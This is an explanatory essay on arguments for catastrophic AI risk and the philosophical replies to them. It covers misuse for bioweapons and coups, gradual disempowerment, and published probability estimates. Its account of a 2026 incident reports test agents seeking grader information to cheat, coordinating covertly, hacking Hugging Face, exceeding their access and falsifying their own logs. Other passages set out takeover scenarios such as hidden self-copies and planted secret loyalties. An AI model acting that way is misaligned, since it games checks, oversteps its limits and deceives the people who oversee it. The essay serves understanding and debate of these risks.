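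Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable, or even that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable. He thinks the pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. They assume that a model has one narrow goal and calculates everything else from it. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models absorb many humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly seems to select among these. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

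Amodei is still worried, for a reason that doesn't require instrumental convergence. Models have proved unpredictable, and companies have already seen them deceive, blackmail and cheat. As models become more capable, he expects some of their odd behavior to be coherent and persistent, and some of that to be destructive. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals, or treat the world as a video game it has to win. He calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control "a recipe for existential danger", whatever the specific scenario.

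This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on any one story, but that also makes it hard to test. Nor does it explain how a model that behaves strangely would become a threat to humanity, since one deranged copy among millions would face all the others. For the threat to grow much, many copies would have to share the fault, and it would have to go unnoticed in testing and last long enough for a plan to succeed. This could happen, since copies of one model do share flaws, and Amodei notes that models can behave differently in tests than in use. But his moderate version still needs something like Carlsmith's premise 5.

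### What philosophers dispute

In 2024, the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini surveyed the arguments for catastrophic risk and treated power-seeking and the intelligence explosion as the two most influential. Much of the debate since has been about instrumental convergence, which supports Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims. The first, which he doesn't dispute, is that power would help an agent reach most goals. The second is that most intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The third is much stronger, and the argument for catastrophe depends on it: that they would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get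 away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often want power without wanting to wipe out their rivals.

Thorstad also disputes the mathematics. Suppose engineers add 90 harmless outcomes, such as counting imaginary sheep, to the ten in the example, and place them in a part of the system that it can never leave once it enters. If the system ranks all 100 outcomes at random, it will prefer one of the harmless ones in 90 percent of rankings, and so go in. If the counting argument works, then, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. A defender could reply that a clever system would see all 90 as much the same, but that would mean the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what the system will do.

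The more serious problem is that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old woman crossing the street, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Thorstad expects a system trained on a vast range of human writing to have similar scruples. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, it answered no and explained why. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer may not match what it would do in the middle of a long and frustrating task.

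Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes random desires and still finds less convergence on shared goals than Bostrom predicted. He argues that rational agents would lean toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping their own desires unchanged, but he doesn't count power-seeking among the convergent goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rational agents would tend to preserve their desires. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do anything its current goals require. If they are right, rationality alone gives an AI no reason to resist when its developers change what it wants.

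Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea of instrumental convergence. He agrees that power is useful for most goals, but finds that this often predicts little, because many choices can't be ranked by power until one knows what the agent wants. For example, whether a million dollars or a million followers brings more power depends on the agent's goal. The problem fades as an agent gets close to absolute power, since being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore a poor guide to today's systems, though a better one to the systems that people fear most.

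These replies seriously weaken the claim that disaster follows from rationality alone, but they do much less to weaken Amodei's version, which doesn't rely on that claim. Thorstad's case also depends on training working fairly well, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether aligning AI will be hard. Kirk-Giannini revisited the argument in a talk listed in MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*. He accepted that recent work challenges its foundations but concluded that there is still "cause for serious concern".

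### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, the clearest real case so far, came a month after Thorstad's paper. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible.

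OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly between July 10 and 13.

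OpenAI says a main cause of the attack was that agents were looking for ways to cheat on their tasks. According to METR, the agents had already worked out the hidden strings, but they wrongly assumed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained them, so they went looking for information about the grader. The attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

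The damage was limited. Agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took login credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI was slow to detect what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how far this had gone. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and by July 8 the agents had built another. OpenAI's security team noticed the intrusion on July 19 and began stopping the tests. The company later found that a monitoring system it already used elsewhere would have issued an alert more than a day before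 the break-in at Hugging Face.

METR's report is a useful check on OpenAI's, but it isn't an audit. Three researchers spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, though METR says every important omission is noted. The researchers also had to rely on AI to read most of the material, and they say it was often unreliable.

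The incident strongly supports part of premise 1, since these systems could plan for days and break into well-run companies. It also supports premise 3 to some extent. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training and that the training had rewarded it, although nobody wanted this. But premise 3 concerns systems that companies deploy, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls of its public products, the rate of such break-ins could fall by a factor of more than 100.

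Some agents also showed something very like instrumental convergence when they stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. Several noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but carried on anyway. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead. This is evidence against Thorstad's hope that moral understanding will keep models from misbehaving, but it isn't decisive, because other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. A few sabotaged the transfer of private data. This mixture of motives fits Amodei's description better than the picture of a single-minded maximizer.

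The incident fits only part of premise 4, because the agents sought power in unintended ways but caused far less than $1 trillion in harm. It is not evidence for or against premises 5 and 6. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and nothing in either report suggests that they wanted lasting control of anything. People ended the episode by stopping the tests.

### Why the loss might be permanent

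Unlike most disasters, a capable AI system with aims of its own would respond to each countermeasure. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, whose contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the cleaners. The AI could behave well until resistance was likely to succeed, and by then it might have hidden copies of itself on many computers. Removing every copy might require shutting down the internet or destroying most of the world's computers. People might also depend on the system for electricity, food deliveries or defense by then, so that switching it off would itself be a catastrophe.

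Human tyrants grow old and die, which gives successors a chance to change course. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975. Software does not age, and if it also protected its goals from change, a successor with different ideas might never take over. The philosophers' dispute over goal preservation matters here because an AI whose goals drifted could stop trying to rule, or its copies could come into conflict.

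The argument depends more on whether the loss of control is permanent than on how many people die. Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators grounded the model worldwide until Boeing had fixed it. According to the control argument, AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to stop it. Humanity could recover from even a very deadly failure if people could still stop the AI, but it could lose its future in a takeover that killed nobody. Calling such a takeover an existential catastrophe is partly an ethical judgment, which may be why the superforecasters gave premise 6 only 40 percent. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI might be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately.

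He doesn't think permanent loss is inevitable either. Nuclear accidents slowed the spread of nuclear power, and a frightening AI failure could likewise lead to recalls, new laws or treaties. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and paused its largest planned training run of this kind. Carlsmith sees three ways such corrections could be inadequate. AI might improve too fast for people to learn from each failure, the failures might stay hidden, or safe systems might cost so much more than risky ones that careful developers fall behind.

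No past incident can show that a loss of control would be permanent, because people regained control every time. Both sides would expect that record so far, so it does little to settle their dispute. How long each incident lasts and whether the fixes hold are more informative. In July 2026, for example, agents rebuilt their message board within three days of OpenAI's first security response, and the company took another eleven days to notice what they were doing with it.

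## How could people cause such harm with AI that obeys them?

Even if the control problem were solved, an AI system that does whatever its user asks would also obey a murderer or a would-be dictator. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares an obedient country of geniuses to a country of mercenaries. He worries that small groups could use such AI to kill on a huge scale, and worries even more that governments or other powerful actors could use it to seize power. Other writers describe a slower route to harm, in which nobody intends it but employers and governments gradually stop needing people.

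### Skill and the wish to kill

Very few people have had both the wish to kill thousands of strangers and the skill to do it. Amodei takes this argument from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and adds that people with the skill may be less likely to have the wish. Someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable temperament, and therefore a lot to lose. Two rare exceptions, neither of which used a contagious agent, were the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent mail bombs for nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

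Amodei fears that AI will give the skill to people who lack the discipline to acquire it. He worries more about coaching than about any single fact a chatbot might reveal. Over weeks or months, a model could guide ordinary people through a process they would otherwise get wrong, much as a support line guides a customer through a repair. Experts could also use AI to attempt something worse than they could manage alone.

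Suppose 1,000 people want to kill on a mass scale, but only one of them has the skill to do it. If AI raised that number to 100, there would be 99 more capable attackers without anyone becoming more violent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

A hundred is too many because it assumes that AI gives a beginner everything an expert has. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 can also do the hands-on laboratory work, that 1 in 5 of those can get the materials, and that the police catch half of the remaining people in time.

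| Hypothetical stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Want to kill on a mass scale | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Know how to do it | 1 | 100 |
| Can also do the laboratory work | 1 | 10 |
| Can also get the materials | 0.2 | 2 |
| Also avoid arrest | 0.1 | 1 |

The expected number of attackers with AI falls from 100 to 1, compared with 0.1 without AI, so in this example AI makes an attack ten times more likely rather than a hundred times. Scarce materials and good policing lower both numbers by the same proportion. The need for laboratory work narrows the gap, because it stops beginners but not the expert. Vaccines and protective equipment would not change the number of attackers, but they could reduce deaths in each attack.

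### What happened in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on whether AI can give people hands-on skill, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a working lab. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and let the rest also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus, and participants received goals but no instructions.

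Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterward, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

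The trial doesn't show that AI was harmless. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But participants had an easier job than a real attacker would. They worked in a fully equipped lab and didn't have to buy materials or combine the separate steps into one project.

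Amodei has written that models of the same period were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in relevant areas. The trial's results are consistent with a doubling but are evidence against a tripling. Part of the difference may come from what each side measured, since Anthropic's own 2025 trial had participants write plans but not carry them out.

Anthropic's judgments have become firmer since then. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported only that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of help, so it added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that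 the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had already called this second judgment much less clear than before when it assessed the earlier Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's account of an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Even so, graders had never given any team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake minor variations on existing work for new ideas. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap.

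The trial's result and Anthropic's later judgments can both be correct. Hong and colleagues tested models about a year older than Mythos 5.1 and counted how many beginners finished the work. Anthropic uses automated tests and exercises with people to assess how much a newer model could help, and doesn't require a beginner to succeed in a laboratory. A model could also give meaningful help even if most of its users still failed. Differences in the users' backgrounds explain less of the gap between the two findings, since half of Hong's participants came from biological fields and many would count as having a basic technical background. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the best way to find out how much has changed.

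### Safeguards and motives

Developers also try to keep dangerous abilities away from the public. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Vetted organizations can use Mythos, which has looser limits. But each company's filter covers only its own models, and people who download a model can often remove its safeguards. Amodei says filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. Controls on materials have gaps too. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order DNA filled a test order for a dangerous sequence.

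The objection Amodei finds most persuasive is that few people may have the motive to carry out a biological attack. Most lone attackers are disturbed and impulsive, and few may have the patience for months of laboratory work. A biological weapon could also infect its maker, would be hard to aim at a chosen enemy and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei replies that terrorists sometimes prepare for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did, and that one person with the motive would be enough, even if it is very rare. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk over several years.

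The Aum Shinrikyo case is evidence for both sides. The cult had money, trained scientists and a clear wish to kill, so such groups exist. But it tried to make biological weapons and failed, which suggests that practical skill was a barrier. In the hypothetical example, the motive objection lowers the first row of the table. If only 10 of the 1,000 people would see the work through, every later number would be a hundred times smaller. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people would see the work through, which nobody can measure well, even if the laboratory question has a clear answer.

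Amodei thinks a successful attack could kill millions. Human extinction would require something far worse. He mentions "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that a group of scientists warned about in 2024, but says AI would have to become far more capable than it was in January before it could help anyone create them.

### Coups without soldiers

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Parliament voted the decree down within hours, and some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the check that such disobedience provides, even in established democracies.

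Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each of whom has a 90 percent chance of obeying and decides alone. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model did those jobs and all responded to the order in the same way, the chance would be 90 percent. Their identical responses could also protect a country, because if one copy refused, all 20 would.

A leader could insist on loyal machines. Forethought imagines a government that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state's orders, but nobody has decided which comes first when they conflict. The head of an AI company could also have its AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until some of them controlled military equipment.

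Someone with exclusive access to the most capable AI might not need either kind of loyalty. They could hack an army's drones, or secretly build new weapons without workers who might talk. They may not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from stepping in.

AI could also make the new ruler harder to remove. Strikes would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drone army could obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to refuse. Forethought thinks the heads of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties, while Amodei, who runs such a project, ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those likely to abuse AI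 in this way and AI companies lower down.

The main objection is that these scenarios require AI far beyond today's, including machines that can replace soldiers, and that armies are cautious about giving AI control of weapons. Forethought accepts both points but replies that war or competition could rush an army into using such systems, and that the route through exclusive access doesn't require the army to use them. These replies show that caution could fail, but they don't establish how likely that is.

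Forethought also thinks that precautions could reduce the risk to very low levels. It wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to audit them for hidden loyalties, and it wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. The hardest part may be deciding when a machine should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim that the law is on their side, and few generals would want their weapons to decide who is right. Training AI to refuse also conflicts with the goal of keeping it under control, because a perfectly obedient system would ease fears of an AI takeover but would also be useful to someone plotting a coup.

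A coup in one country would be a national disaster, but it would not by itself threaten humanity. Forethought adds that rapid progress could let the leading AI country dominate all the others, and that AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely. Both claims depend on one country gaining and keeping a very large lead. The argument that such coups could threaten humanity is therefore much less certain than the claim that AI could make coups easier.

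### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it, which limits how much it can harm them.

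If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not. Governments would feel the same pressure from rival states. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people.

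The early stages might look like success. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while labor's share of it fell from 60 percent to 10. Workers as a group would earn about 1.7 times as much as before but have far less influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues would call the process an existential catastrophe if people could no longer reverse it, even if it began without violence.

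Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which could make it harder for people to notice the harm and stop it. They also argue that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them.

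Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual accounts of this kind show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and include the feedback that makes things worse but not the feedback that corrects it. People also act on what they expect, as when frightened customers withdraw their money and ruin a sound bank, so campaigns against AI could change its course before it had replaced most workers. Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because he thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the worst disruptions.

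His criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Resistance would have a much better chance early, while employers still need workers who can strike and armies still need soldiers who can refuse orders. Even then, a country that limited AI by itself might fall behind its rivals.

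Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes these slower dangers from sudden ones. On the usual view, which she calls decisive, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt event such as an AI takeover. On her alternative, accumulative view, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy might keep running smoothly with people no longer in charge.

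The accumulative view links the concerns of researchers who study present harms, such as biased or deceptive AI, with those of researchers who worry about extinction. The two groups often treat these concerns as separate, but if Kasirzadeh is right, reducing present harms would also make extinction or permanent collapse less likely.

Jedlička's objection applies here too, because societies often repair damage before it builds up. Europe lost at least a third of its people to the Black Death and still recovered. Kasirzadeh argues that modern systems depend on one another so closely that failures can spread and reinforce each other, which might make recovery harder. But she leaves open how to identify when the damage becomes critical. Without a way to do that, nobody can tell whether a given rise in disinformation or unemployment brings collapse noticeably closer or is a serious problem that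 society will get over.

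## How probable is a catastrophe, and does the probability have to be high?

Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI think it probably won't happen. They worry because the size of a possible loss matters as well as its probability, much as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### Probability times size

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by the number of deaths it would cause. A 90 percent chance of an accident that kills 100 people gives 90 expected deaths. A 1 percent chance of human extinction gives 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. That figure is an average of two outcomes, no deaths and 8 billion deaths, weighted by their probabilities, so it isn't a forecast of how many people would die.

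On this view, even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. Lowering it by 0.01 of a percentage point, from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, would save 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected lives, about two-thirds of the number killed on the world's roads each year.

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more public spending against catastrophes, even without counting people who are not yet born. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, cutting the chance that everyone in the United States dies by 0.01 of a percentage point would be worth about $440 billion.

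The same method can also count against caution. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in 50 through better medicine, delaying it by a year would result in 1.2 million more deaths. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points. The probability of catastrophe doesn't have to be high for the danger to matter, but anyone choosing a policy needs a rough idea of that probability and of how much the policy would change it.

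### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI. In the fall of 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those it contacted. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. A second group estimated the chance of this happening within 100 years, and its median was also 5 percent. A third group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent.

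Those answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the change of wording doubled the median. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gives the same pair of medians for AI Impacts' 2022 survey, so the inconsistency appears in more than one sample.

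In a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median of 2.1 percent among the superforecasters and 12 percent among the AI specialists. For extinction, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were about 0.4 and 3 percent, respectively.

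The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, which it asked about catastrophe in its ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Slow progress means that in 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that by then it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

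The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

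### Estimates from inside the labs

Personal estimates get more attention than surveys, but reporters often drop the conditions attached to these estimates. In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The Indian newspaper Mint reported that he meant outcomes such as the destabilization of society, existential threats or severe misuse. He set no deadline, and the figure isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction.

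On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* summarizes later interviews in which he said that current models pose no risk of extinction, but that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

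Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Jacob Coxon in a post that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a second post, he described the risk from present models as low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes both posts.

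Unlike Coxon, who resigned, Hubinger posted as a current employee. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and referred to "our latest Risk Report". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* says he had not left, and at the end of September Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* still described him as holding the same job.

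The host of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) appeared to credit Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, and a Hungarian report, 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026), attributed it to Anthropic as a company. Anthropic's own August assessment was narrower in scope. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models to be low, though with less confidence than before. Hubinger can accept that assessment and still worry about later systems.

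Other researchers and executives have given figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and Elon Musk's estimate of a risk of up to 20 percent. 444 reported in October that Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, saw around a 50 percent chance that building smarter-than-human AI ends in humanity's destruction.

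| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
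| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |
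| Irving, October 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI destroys humanity | None | About 50% |

Two of the 10 percent figures show how little these numbers have in common. If the risk is spread evenly, Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, while the expert panel's 10 percent by 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year. Hubinger's event is also far worse, since up to nine-tenths of humanity could survive an event that meets the panel's threshold. Only the panel's figure is conditional on rapid progress.

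The people answering also differ. Someone who expects AI to be harmless is unlikely to make a career of aligning it, so a safety team will probably be more worried than AI researchers in general. The team could still be right, since its members may also know more.

### Probabilities without a track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of these estimates should guide governments. An insurer can estimate the odds of a car crash from records of millions of them. Astronomers have no record of asteroids ending civilizations, but they can calculate the odds from craters, orbits and well-tested physics. Extinction by AI has neither a base rate nor a tested model, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, expressing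 that judgment as a percentage doesn't make it more reliable.

A forecaster's record on other questions is surprisingly little help in judging their estimate of a small risk. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If the true risk of each was 1 percent, there was a 37 percent chance that none would happen. If it was one in 10,000, the chance was 99 percent. The record therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster was about right or a hundred times too high. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, correcting an error of that size would lower the expected deaths from 80 million to 800,000.

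Of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, so its forecasts can be partly checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. But participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly.

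The least worried group was also the most surprised by AI's progress, which is a reason to distrust forecasts of low risk that depend on powerful AI being far away. The group's surprise is much weaker evidence about what would happen once such AI existed, which is where Carlsmith and the superforecasters who examined his premises disagreed most.

Another common reply is that governments have to act without good numbers. A legislature that does nothing is behaving as if the risk were small, whether or not it writes down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that, to act legitimately, a government that imposes heavy burdens on its citizens must give them a justification they can examine, and somebody's intuition isn't one. This argument is persuasive against drastic measures such as a ban on training new models, but less so against measures that impose little burden, which governments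 often adopt on informed judgment alone.

According to Axios, a 10 percent estimate inside a lab can express great uncertainty. Outsiders tend to hear it as an engineering figure. The US nuclear regulator, for example, wants the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to stay below about one in 10,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate comes to a hundred times that, for a far worse event, but engineers calculate the reactor figure from the failure records of pumps, valves and generators, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

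### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Expected-value reasoning has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and give him a huge number of extra years of happy life. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If a large enough stake can outweigh any doubt, even an improbable story about the end of the world could justify almost anything.

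Pascal's mugging depends on a stake that can grow without limit. If only people alive today count, the stake stops at eight billion lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them all comes to 0.008 expected deaths, too few to justify handing over a wallet. Most estimates of AI risk are also not that small. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is about 1 percent, and wearing a seat belt is a sensible response to that risk.

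The objection is much stronger against arguments that count future generations. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Nobody could measure such a small reduction or show that a project had achieved it, yet it would outweigh almost any good that people can observe.

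Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), disputes how much is at stake. If every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*, the expected number of future centuries is (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. At a 20 percent risk per century, humanity can expect four more. Removing the risk from this century alone raises that to five. At a 1 percent risk, the total rises from 99 to 100. The gain is always one century, because people who survive this century still face the same risk in the next.

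In Thorstad's model, the value of safety is therefore large but far from astronomical, and people who think every century is very dangerous have the least reason to expect a vast future. People who do expect one usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that risk will fall sharply once humanity survives it. A well-aligned superintelligence might lower the risk in this way. But for this reply to work, risk would have to fall steeply and stay low for a very long time, and Thorstad finds the arguments for that weak.

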